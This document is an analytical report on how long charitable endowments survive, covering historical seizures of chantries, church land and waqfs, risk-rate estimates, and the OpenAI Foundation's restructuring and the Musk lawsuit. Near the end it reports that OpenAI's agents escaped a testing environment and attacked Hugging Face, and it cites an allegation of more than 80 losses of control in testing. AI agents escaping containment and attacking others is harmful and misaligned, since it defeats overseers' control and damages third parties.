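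British governments do not always use this power, even when it would be convenient. Parliament could have passed an Act to put Gaspard Farrer's National Fund towards the national debt, but the attorney general went to the High Court instead. A founder in Britain can rely on this restraint while it lasts, but she can't enforce it.

### What stops a legislature and what makes it pay or wait

American constitutional law protects a charity from a state legislature most strongly when the charity is working and under private control. New Hampshire lost for this reason. Massachusetts also lost, even though most of the Lexington library's trustees were public officials, because Cary had set out in detail who should manage her gift. A founder who wants this protection should avoid naming a city or state as trustee and should specify in her deed how the trustees must act. Even then, a state court applying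 the modern Contract Clause test might let lawmakers change a trust that was no longer doing much good.

Under the takings clauses, a government can seize a trust's assets if it pays for them. This discourages seizure as a way of raising money, because the government has to pay about as much as it gains. Lawmakers who need money are more likely to tax the trust, or to wait until the trust asks them for something, as Empire did.

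Litigation also takes time. Pennsylvania's judges kept Girard's racial condition in force for years after the Supreme Court had ruled against it, and a similar delay could protect a better term. The New York case lasted only about three years, but there the lawmakers, the attorney general and Empire itself all wanted the change.

Congress has the most freedom. The Contract Clause does not apply to it, a state rule like the one in the Cary case cannot bind it, and it has wide power to tax. An AI benefit trust under the best state law could still lose much of its income to a federal tax on large holdings of AI shares. The trustees would have to defeat that tax in Congress, since they would have little chance in court.

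## When states took endowments wholesale, and how often it happens

The American lawmakers in the last section acted against one charity or a small group at a time. Other governments have taken or rewritten thousands of endowments at once. (An endowment is property whose income pays for a lasting purpose, whether a trustee, a corporation or a church holds it.) Action on this scale is rare, but a founder who wants her school to last for centuries has to allow for it, and a well-drafted deed offers little protection once a state has decided to end every endowment like hers.

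### Chantries, church land, schools and hospitals

Rich people in medieval England endowed chantries, which paid priests to say masses for the founder's soul. In 1545 Parliament let Henry VIII take their property. The reasons given in the Act were that founders' heirs and others were taking the money, and that the king's wars with France and Scotland were costly. Most chantries were still running when Henry died in January 1547. Later that year, under his Protestant son Edward VI, a second Act closed them, more than 2,000 in all. The main reason was now religious, as Parliament held that masses for the dead rested on a false belief in purgatory. Parliament promised to use the property for schools and the poor, but the Crown sold much of the land to pay for war. It kept many chantry schools open, but took their land and instead paid the teachers a fixed salary, which inflation eroded.

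By 1789 the French crown was close to bankruptcy, and the Catholic Church owned somewhere between 6% and 10% of the country's land. On November 2 the revolutionary National Assembly voted to put all church property at the nation's disposal. Talleyrand, the bishop who had proposed this, argued that the clergy did not own the land outright, because donors had given it for worship and the relief of the poor. The nation could therefore take the land if it paid for both. The government sold the land and issued a paper currency backed by it. In 1794 the revolutionaries took the hospitals' endowments too, but two years later they returned what they had not sold. The buyers of church land kept it, and in 1801 the pope agreed not to challenge them.

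Britain's Endowed Schools Act 1869 allowed school endowments to be redirected but sent no money to the Treasury. A royal commission had found many old grammar schools teaching badly or hardly at all, often under rules written centuries earlier. The Act let three commissioners rewrite the terms of these schools' endowments. They moved some boys' endowments to new schools for girls and replaced many free places for local children with fees and scholarships. They needed the consent of a school's governors to change the terms of a gift less than 50 years old. In 1874 a new government abolished their commission, which had made many enemies, and gave its powers to the Charity Commission.

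The National Health Service Act 1946 went further. In July 1948 it transferred more than 1,000 voluntary hospitals, which charities had built and run, to the Minister of Health without compensation. Teaching hospitals kept their endowments under new boards, but the other hospitals' endowments went into a common fund, which the minister shared out across the service. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who wrote the plan, thought it wrong for a hospital to depend on private charity. The money still paid for hospitals, but a donor who had endowed one in her own town could no longer be sure her gift would be spent there.

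### A bargain between rulers and owners

The Islamic waqf was probably the largest system of endowments that states have ever dismantled. A waqf is a trust under Islamic law whose founder gives up property, originally only land and buildings, to pay for a stated service forever. Its legal form took shape from about 755. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran 2001) reports that roughly 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue at the end of the eighteenth century. Waqfs paid for most mosques and nearly all soup kitchens, and also for inns, hospitals, fountains and a lighthouse on the Black Sea.

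Kuran, an economist, asks why rulers allowed so much property to escape their taxes. His answer starts with a commitment problem like that of the founder who promises to give away future wealth. A sultan who promised not to seize his subjects' land had good reason to break his word in the next emergency. Owners knew this, so they put little trust in the promise, and they would not lend him enough to get through the emergency either. The waqf served both sides better. An owner who endowed a soup kitchen could shelter part of his wealth in the same foundation, often with a tax reduction, and the ruler got a soup kitchen he did not have to pay for. Kuran calls this exchange, which nobody negotiated, an implicit contract.

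A founder could keep benefiting from the property he sheltered in a waqf. He could appoint himself as its first manager, a post that usually paid 10% to 15% of the income, and put his relatives on the payroll. He could also use the waqf to get around the Qur'an's fixed shares of inheritance. But he usually had to give the public something in return. Of the waqfs registered in the Ottoman Empire in the eighteenth century, 18% were purely charitable, 75% mainly benefited a family but also paid for substantial public services, and only 7% did nothing for outsiders.

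Religion discouraged rulers from seizing waqfs, because a ruler who robbed one looked impious. Officials also had a financial reason to protect them. In eighteenth-century Turkey, members of the ruling class founded 80% to 90% of all waqfs, so an official who advised the sultan to seize them would have risked his own family's money. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took scores of waqfs to pay for his army and public works. The anger this caused influenced the struggle over his succession, and his son Bayezid II gave the land back.

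Rulers got around the taboo by claiming that the founder had never really owned the property, so the waqf had never been valid. After taking Egypt, the Ottomans demanded documents from every waqf and claimed substantial property from those that could not prove their title, while advertising their respect for the rest. Kuran concludes that waqf property was much safer than ordinary private property, although confiscations were common. He relies on a series of episodes and does not count how often each kind of property was seized.

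### What the rules cost

The manager of a waqf had to follow the founder's instructions exactly. If the deed told him to grow cabbages on a farm, he could not plant apple trees. If the founder had endowed an inn for caravans and the trade route moved, he could not spend the money on a port. As a last resort, if a waqf became useless, the law gave its property to the poor. Many Ottoman deeds also allowed a standard list of changes, but the manager could normally use that list only once.

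Waqfs that held cash show how a single fixed term can ruin an endowment. They became common in the sixteenth century and earned their income by lending. Founders often fixed the interest rate in the deed. When market rates rose, some managers in Bursa borrowed from their own waqfs at the old rate, lent the money to moneylenders in Istanbul and Ankara at the new one, and kept the difference. Only a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century. The economic historian Murat Çizakça, whom Kuran cites, blames the fixed rates.

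Other historians find the system more flexible. An Algerian waqf grew over two centuries because its founder had let managers buy and sell, and a Palestinian jurist once allowed the endowment of a deserted mosque to go to another mosque simply because that seemed sensible. Kuran replies that court records omit the changes people never attempted because a lawsuit would have cost too much. That is a fair point, but it makes his estimate of the damage hard to test. He adds that when managers could adapt only by bending the law, people came to respect it less. Kuran (2013) also argues that the waqf hindered democracy in the region.

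### How the bargain ended

In the nineteenth century, residents of Middle Eastern cities began to want sewers, street lighting and piped water in their homes, as in the richer parts of London and Paris. A waqf that had maintained one public fountain since 1600 could not build a water network, and it had no power to merge with the waqfs that maintained other fountains. Istanbul got a modern municipality in 1856 and Tunis in 1858. The new city governments could take over waqf property if they paid for it. European governments encouraged them to do so, partly because waqfs kept valuable land away from European buyers.

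Governments then moved against the endowments themselves. Egypt's ruler Muhammad Ali had already taken over much of the country's endowed farmland early in the nineteenth century. In September 1952, two months after a military coup, Egypt's new government abolished family waqfs as part of its land reform and divided their property among those entitled to the income. The next year it let a ministry redirect the income of charitable waqfs regardless of the founder's terms. In Turkey, by one estimate that Kuran cites, waqfs held three-quarters of all arable land in 1923, when the republic began. On the day in March 1924 that it abolished the caliphate, the republic also abolished the religious ministry that had supervised waqfs and put them under a government directorate.

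Kuran thinks rigidity broke the system because, as waqfs became less useful, fewer people minded when a government took them. This fits the cities well but doesn't explain every case. In 1829, soon after winning independence from the Ottomans, Greece's new government took waqf land covering about a third of the country. It would probably have done so however well the land was managed, because the land belonged to the old rulers' institutions.

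### The arguments for taking, and for keeping faith

Reformers in France and Britain had meanwhile argued against perpetual endowments in general. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, wrote the article on foundations in the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He thought that founders acted largely from vanity, and that even a wise one could not keep his successors enthusiastic or foresee what people would need. He noted that Europe was still full of leper hospitals, although leprosy had almost disappeared. If every founder's wishes bound the living forever, he argued, the dead would in time control all the land. He concluded that a government had an undoubted right to redirect or abolish old foundations. He preferred charities funded by yearly subscriptions, because donors would stop paying for a useless one.

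John Stuart Mill was more careful in an 1833 essay on church and corporation property. He argued that trustees hold an endowment for others, so the state does not rob the trustees by changing its use, provided it protects people who already depend on the income. It also does not rob a founder who has been dead long enough. Mill would have enforced a founder's terms during his life and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could foresee. After that, the state could change them, but it should normally keep the money for a related purpose such as education.

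Arthur Hobhouse, one of the three commissioners under the 1869 Act, collected his lectures in *The Dead Hand* (1880). He argued that the public did not have to accept a gift on whatever terms the giver liked, and that every endowment should have a living owner who could use it for present needs. Some donors have agreed with him and limited the life of their own gifts. Thelin and Trollinger use the history of these donors in *Forever is a Long Time* to question American universities' attachment to perpetual endowments.

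Edmund Burke attacked the French seizure in 1790, arguing that a government's first duty was to protect its citizens' property and that paying its creditors came second. If it could take the Church's land because it was in debt, he argued, no owner was safe. According to Kuran's history, people paid for soup kitchens and hospitals partly because they expected the state to leave the endowments alone. Mill himself defended endowments in 1869 against critics who wanted to abolish them. He argued that endowments could support ideas that neither the market nor the majority would pay for, and that a government that ran everything would try fewer things.

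These writers disagree less than they seem to about very old endowments. Burke's argument is strongest for a recent gift whose donor relied on the state's word, and Parliament in effect accepted it in the 50-year rule of 1869. Turgot's is strongest for an endowment whose purpose has disappeared, such as a leper hospital with no lepers left to treat. The hard case is an old endowment that still works well, because Mill's rule would let the state rewrite it and Burke's would not.

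### What the takings had in common

| Taking | New regime or religion | What the state wanted | Was the purpose still accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chantries, 1545–47 | New official religion by 1547 | Money for war and an end to masses for the dead | No |
| French church property, 1789 | Revolution | Money to pay its debts | Yes, at state expense |
| English endowed schools, 1869 | No | Better secondary schools | Yes |
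| British hospitals, 1946 | No, only a newly elected party | A national hospital service | Yes |
| Turkish waqfs, 1924 | New secular republic | Control of religious institutions | In part |
| Egyptian family waqfs, 1952 | Military coup | Land reform | No |

A change of regime or religion came before four of the six episodes. Debt or war drove two of them, and in France the Church's wealth made it an obvious target. Six are too few for statistics, and people remember them because they were dramatic.

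The two British cases from quieter times may matter more for an AI benefit trust. Parliament took control of schools and hospitals because it approved of their purpose and thought it could serve that purpose better. A government that introduced a basic income and wanted one system for everyone could likewise take over an AI trust that paid an income to people who had lost their jobs. The money would still go to people without work, but the trustees would no longer decide who received it.

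### Endowments that survived

Some endowments survived. The 1545 Act had also allowed Henry VIII to seize the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge. He had Cambridge's finances surveyed, found the colleges fairly poor, and then founded a large one of his own, Trinity. The 1547 Act exempted both universities. A legal scholar whom Kuran cites thinks that the original statutes of Merton College, Oxford, which dates from 1264, would have passed as a waqf deed if written in Arabic. Merton may therefore have outlived most waqfs more because of where it was than because of how its founder drafted its terms.

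The colleges kept their property, but in the nineteenth century Parliament had their statutes rewritten, opened them to people outside the Church of England and let fellows marry. Merton's survival as a college therefore doesn't show that its founder's wishes survived. In the discussion of *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a reader makes the general point that many institutions have lasted for centuries only by changing their values wholesale.

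The Fuggerei in Augsburg, Germany, has changed far less. The banker Jakob Fugger founded this group of small houses for the city's poor Catholics, and his deed dates from 1521. The yearly rent is still one Rhenish guilder, or 88 euro cents, and residents still promise to say three prayers a day for the founder's family. Bombs destroyed much of it in 1944, and the foundation rebuilt it. The foundation's income comes mainly from forests. Being a family foundation rather than a monastery probably helped it when German rulers seized church lands in 1803. It has also always been small and has housed people the city would otherwise have had to help.

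Waqfs could last too. Hurrem, the wife of Suleyman the Magnificent, founded a soup kitchen in Jerusalem in 1552 and gave it 26 villages. Kuran reports that in 1789 its manager was still refusing to hire a money changer, although some staff wanted one.

### Putting a yearly rate on loss

Supporters of "patient philanthropy", the idea that donors should invest for decades or centuries before giving, have tried to use this history to estimate a yearly risk. The economist Philip Trammell gave the best-known figure in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*. After a "cursory look" at foundations and institutions of the past thousand years, he put the combined rate of seizure and drift from the founder's values at a "very tentative" 0.5% a year.

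An institution that faces the same risk *r* every year has a (1 − *r*)ᵗ chance of surviving *t* years. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, its chance of surviving two centuries is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Institutions facing this risk last 200 years on average, but half are gone after about 140, because a few very old ones raise the average.

Hoeijmakers (2020), in *The case for investing to give later*, estimated loss and drift separately. His lower limit for loss, 0.1% a year, was based on an estimate of the risk of human extinction, which no fund would survive. His upper limit, 4%, was the rate at which American nonprofits close. He guessed that drift would be 2% for a well-designed fund, but warned that he had spent hardly any time on most of his numbers. The table adds the rate implied by Kuran's cash waqfs, which is about 1.6% a year if a fifth survive a century.

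| Yearly risk | Basis | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Lower limit for loss (Hoeijmakers) | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.5% | Seizure and drift together (Trammell) | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 1.6% | Cash waqfs (Kuran) | 20% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | Drift alone (Hoeijmakers) | 13% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | Closures of American nonprofits (Hoeijmakers) | 1.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

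Hoeijmakers was preparing a study for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The charity's *Investing to give report* (2020) estimated that a donor who invested $1 million for ten years would, on average, do nine times as much good as one who gave it away at once. Of the three factors in its model, the risk of losing the fund or its purpose mattered least. This is largely because the period was short: even a 2% yearly risk leaves an 82% chance of surviving ten years. We can therefore infer little from the result about a trust meant to last two hundred years. Founders Pledge also considered its advice less valid for donors with more than $100 million.

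Patient philanthropists can accept risks that would worry a trust's beneficiaries. At 5% growth, $1,000 becomes about $17.3 million in 200 years. If the trust has a 37% chance of surviving that long, the expected value is still about $6.3 million, so a donor who cares only about expected value would invest. Someone who will need an income from the trust in 2226 would care more about the 63% chance that it will be gone.

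The evidence for all these rates is weak. Trammell did not list the institutions he had checked. He left out family trusts, which had done badly, because he thought the large philanthropic funds he had in mind would not resemble them. He also found drift hard to date. Medieval religious orders, for example, took vows of poverty but owned palaces 200 years later. When reformers broke away to restore the old simplicity, the money stayed with the order they had left. A rate that counts only total loss also misses lesser damage, such as when a chantry school's land was swapped for a fixed salary.

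The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks Trammell is far too optimistic, and points out in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* that temples, monasteries and waqfs across the world were all meant to be permanent, yet most are gone. Trammell answered that their failures were not independent. One conquest can end a thousand waqfs in a year, and those thousand failures should be counted as one event. At a risk of 0.5% a year, a waqf would have a 0.7% chance of lasting a millennium, and a country could easily lose all its waqfs at once even if the yearly risk were no higher than that.

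Trammell is right about the statistics, but if seizures come in bursts, a founder can't protect her gift by splitting it among ten trusts in the same country. A constant yearly rate also describes the danger poorly. A chantry founded in 1340 was fairly safe for two hundred years and then almost certain to close in 1547. Gwern adds that trustees can do great damage without any seizure. The estate of Wellington Burt, an American timber magnate, lost about three-quarters of its real value over almost a century in which the country grew much richer.

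The risk may also rise with a fund's size. Trammell took this worry seriously but was unsure of it, since a rich fund can spend more on lawyers and lobbying. He thought many separate funds would attract less hostility than one that owned a large share of the economy. The history of the waqf supports both views, since waqfs kept growing for a thousand years but states took them when they held a large part of the land.

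### Would an AI transition be another break?

We can't tell from history whether rapid progress in AI would make endowments as vulnerable as French church land was in 1789 or leave them as safe as the Fuggerei. If AI replaced many workers, governments could lose much of their revenue from taxes on wages and face a fiscal crisis just as trusts holding AI shares became visibly very rich. But governments could also tax the AI companies' profits and not need the trusts' money, and voters who received payments from a trust would have good reason to defend it. Trammell thought AI might even make property more secure, by helping institutions monitor whether trustees kept to their purpose, or might make everyone so rich that nobody needed charity. The institutions behind his 0.5% figure went through wars, revolutions and changes of religion, but nothing like rapid progress in AI.

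## The OpenAI Foundation: charitable control of an AI company under pressure

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and is the richest charity that controls an AI company. It is a charitable corporation, not a trust. In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control. Two state attorneys general negotiated to keep much of that control, and Elon Musk, an early donor, lost a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust.

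### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that by 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

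In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's management. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive and did so in November 2023, but it could not prevent his return soon afterward.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have given the business to a new company and left the nonprofit to run projects in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and advocates who had opposed the plan, the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers and a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion, between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation. In May 2025, after talks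 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the revised deal, which it called a recapitalisation, on October 28.

The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must normally balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The Foundation received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the total. Microsoft had 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. By May 2026 OpenAI's lawyers were valuing the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion in a company worth $852 billion, which suggests new share issues had diluted the Foundation's share to less than a quarter.

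The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Aguilar (2026) warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. This is an advantage for the charity because, unlike the Hershey trustees, it can sell ordinary shares to fund grants without giving up control of the company.

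Other shareholders can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share counts equally and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, removal would need the votes of about nine-tenths of the other shares. If the Foundation had sold its ordinary shares, two-thirds of the shares would be enough. The Foundation would choose the replacements in either case.

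### What the charity gave up

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity, but it had a right to all profits above the caps. The recapitalisation replaced that right with the 26% stake and a warrant, which entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not published the number of shares or the details of the old caps.

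As a hypothetical example, suppose the caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company earned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old terms and would receive $260 billion with a 26% stake. If the company earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old terms but would receive only $2.6 trillion from its stake, plus whatever the warrant added. The Foundation is therefore much better off under the new terms if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and possibly much worse off if AI creates the enormous profits that the caps were meant to share.

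Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. The Foundation's directors are supposed to stop unsafe releases, but the charity could lose its extra shares if they delay one.

### Why trust law applied at all

A charitable corporation must use its property for charity. California's law on supervising charities covers both trusts and charitable corporations, including corporations from other states that hold assets in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

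Opponents of the restructuring petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act. In a letter to him in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replied that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

A donor generally can't sue a charity merely for changing direction, so Musk made the narrower claim that his gifts had created a charitable trust, with OpenAI as the trustee. Fortune (2025) explained that without such a trust he would have no standing to challenge the restructuring.

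### What the two states secured

California Attorney General Bonta's office signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. The table lists the memorandum's main promises and their limits.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | Limits and details |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The company's mission is identical to the charity's | The charity keeps its mission "as of the Recapitalization", with no express promise about later years |
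| Control | The charity alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them | This lasts while the charity holds its Class N shares, which its board may give up |
| Approval rights | The company needs the charity's consent to change its mission, sell itself or weaken the Class N shares | The charity's board is free to consent |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Other decisions, such as lobbying, fall outside this rule |
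| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the charity can demand safeguards or halt a model's release | A non-public document from September 2024 defines some of its powers |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other "current" director serve only on the charity's board | All the other directors may serve on both boards |
| Independent directors | Most of the company's directors have no management role or compromising interest | The company's own board decides who qualifies |
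| Support for the charity | The company provides research, models and staff help without charge | If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides |
| Reporting | The company reports publicly each year, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office quarterly | The reports must show progress towards the mission, but no clause lists their contents |
| Notice | The charity gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorney general gets time to object but no veto |

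The memorandum also covers measures to protect teenagers and yearly training for directors who sit on both boards. The charity must pay reasonable costs if the attorney general hires experts to review a proposed change.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a separate statement that she would not object, on largely the same conditions. Her office had hired an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. Her conditions require the company to use the principles in the OpenAI Charter, an earlier statement of the organisation's aims. One is a commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but notes that the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

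Some of California's terms benefit the state more than humanity. The first clause keeps the charity's and the company's headquarters in California, as far as the directors' duties allow. Moving either requires the same 21 days' notice as selling control. The preamble praises OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue. Pennsylvania's attorney general had likewise defended local jobs at Hershey.

### Who can enforce the memorandum, and who can end it

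The parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. No clause gives donors, employees or the public a right to enforce the promises. A lawyer employed by OpenAI's operating business signed for the charity, including its promise to the state that it would control that business.

The memorandum has no expiry date. Neither side can end it alone, but both can end it together in writing. It has no amendment clause, though parties to an agreement can normally change it by consent. A future attorney general and a future Foundation board could therefore loosen or cancel the terms without asking anyone else, as Pennsylvania's attorney general and the Hershey trustees did with their 2002 reform agreement.

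The attorney general also keeps his ordinary powers. His promise not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his rights. If the Foundation's board decided to surrender its Class N shares, he could argue that the directors were breaching their duty to the mission. The 21 days' notice gives him time to go to court before they act, if the surrender counts as one of the listed changes.

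### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million according to the figure used at trial, though Fortune had earlier reported around $45 million. He sued in 2024, and in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. According to Local News Matters, she said it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. But she agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes irreparable harm, and she expedited that part of the case.

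In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. She refused in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she considered the evidence unclear. Musk claimed he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit.

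The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. There was no trust deed, so the lawyers argued over old messages. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes texts from 2015 in which Altman asked for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely.

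Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had moved the nonprofit's staff and inventions into the business and made themselves and their investors rich. They produced Brockman's old journal, in which he had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

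OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money had come with "no strings attached" and that Musk's wishes were too vague to create a trust. They said he had supported a for-profit arm as long as he could control it, and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. They also argued that he had missed the three-year deadline to sue for breach of charitable trust, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he could not have known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps.

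On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both remaining claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, had been filed too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was only advisory, so the decision was Gonzalez Rogers's. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, saying that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

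Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had broken one. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" because, he said, it meant that Musk had held his claims back as a weapon against a competitor. At most, that describes the jury's view of his delay in suing. If Musk had won, the defendants might have had to pay as much as $150 billion, but the money would have gone to the Foundation, not to him.

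Musk and his lawyers said they would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge expected Musk to struggle, because when the time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes a law professor as saying that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, though the judge's own decision does. Even a successful appeal might only send the case back for a second trial. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse, said it was "not quite clear" whether any court would ever reach the main issues.

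Musk's case shows how hard it can be for a donor to decide when to sue to hold a charity to its purpose. OpenAI changed in steps, in 2019, 2023 and 2025, and a donor in that position may be unable to prove much harm after the first step but may be out of time after the last. With a signed deed that listed forbidden changes, Musk would at least have known which step broke the terms.

### The first year under the memorandum

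The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that graded the company after a year, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Two bank executives who joined in July 2026 serve on both. If the Foundation's board voted on whether to remove the company's directors, most of the voters would be those same directors.

The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. Ten months earlier, Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise who did not serve on the company's board, and Christiano fits that description. The website nevertheless dismisses his appointment as public relations after an uproar over safety. The appointment satisfies Delaware's condition. It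 may not satisfy California's, which requires a "current" director, because Christiano was not on the board in October 2025. If "current" refers to that date, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board.

The website also objects to deals in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. Some of the website's other criticisms are weaker. It treats proper staffing of the safety committee as a requirement of the memorandum, but none of the 28 clauses mentions staff or a budget for the committee. It also accuses OpenAI of dropping "safety" from its mission statement, but the memorandum protects the mission as worded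 in the charity's certificate of incorporation, so a change to another document would not by itself break the promise.

OpenAI rejects the charge that it has neglected its charity. Responding to the January ruling, it said it was focused on "empowering the OpenAI Foundation", which it called one of the best-resourced nonprofits ever. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to making society more resilient to AI, but as of November 2025 it had not said when it would spend the money.

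The hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation, served a subpoena in September and sued in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the Foundation. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts. If true, the second allegation would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in the memorandum to give his office "timely information about its operations".

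Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which he could also have used against a company that no charity controls. The suit shows that he is willing to confront OpenAI, but it does not test whether the memorandum works. It also puts him in an awkward position, because any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable money he is supposed to protect.

The company has been preparing to sell shares to the public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that it filed confidentially in June 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Days later, news broke that 42 state attorneys general were jointly investigating its treatment of users. Bracy and Aguilar, whose coalition includes more than 50 organisations, want the federal securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI explains what the Foundation's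 powers could cost investors. A listing would give the company many more shareholders with a reason to resent those powers, and the daily share price would show what a safety decision had cost them, much as Hershey's did in 2002.

### Did officials save the charity or help to shrink it?

One view is that the attorneys general kept a charity in charge of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The December 2024 plan supports this view, because under it the nonprofit would have lost control and received perhaps a third to three-quarters of the percentage it eventually got. The two attorneys general, with outside advisers, persuaded the company to change course before it had signed anything irreversible. Musk, by contrast, spent three weeks at trial without obtaining a ruling on the trust.

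The other view, which takes 2019 as its baseline, is that insiders renegotiated a charitable promise and officials agreed to the change. In 2019 the nonprofit managed the business, owned all profits above the caps and had the right to govern AGI. It now has only part of its power to manage the business, and has lost both its claim to all profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google, but it never had to prove this in open court. In the Barnes case, Judge Ott at least demanded proof that moving the gallery was the least drastic remedy, and published his doubts.

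The views differ mainly in their starting point, and both are consistent with the documents. The attorneys general got a good result compared with the plan they were reviewing, but OpenAI had chosen that plan, and an ambitious opening proposal can make a large loss look like a compromise. Whether the charity's remaining powers have any practical effect depends on how its directors use them.

The best evidence would be the safety committee's records from before and after the Hugging Face attack. The first view would be much stronger if they showed Kolter's committee delaying a profitable model over the executives' objections, or the Foundation replacing a company director who had ignored it. A decision to move more directors off the company's board, or to publish the terms of the warrant and the committee's powers, would also strengthen that view. The second view would be stronger if the Foundation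 agreed to weaken its Class N rights after the listing, if its grants mainly helped to sell OpenAI's products, or if a later attorney general quietly agreed to end the memorandum.

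## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a purpose trust that others can amend

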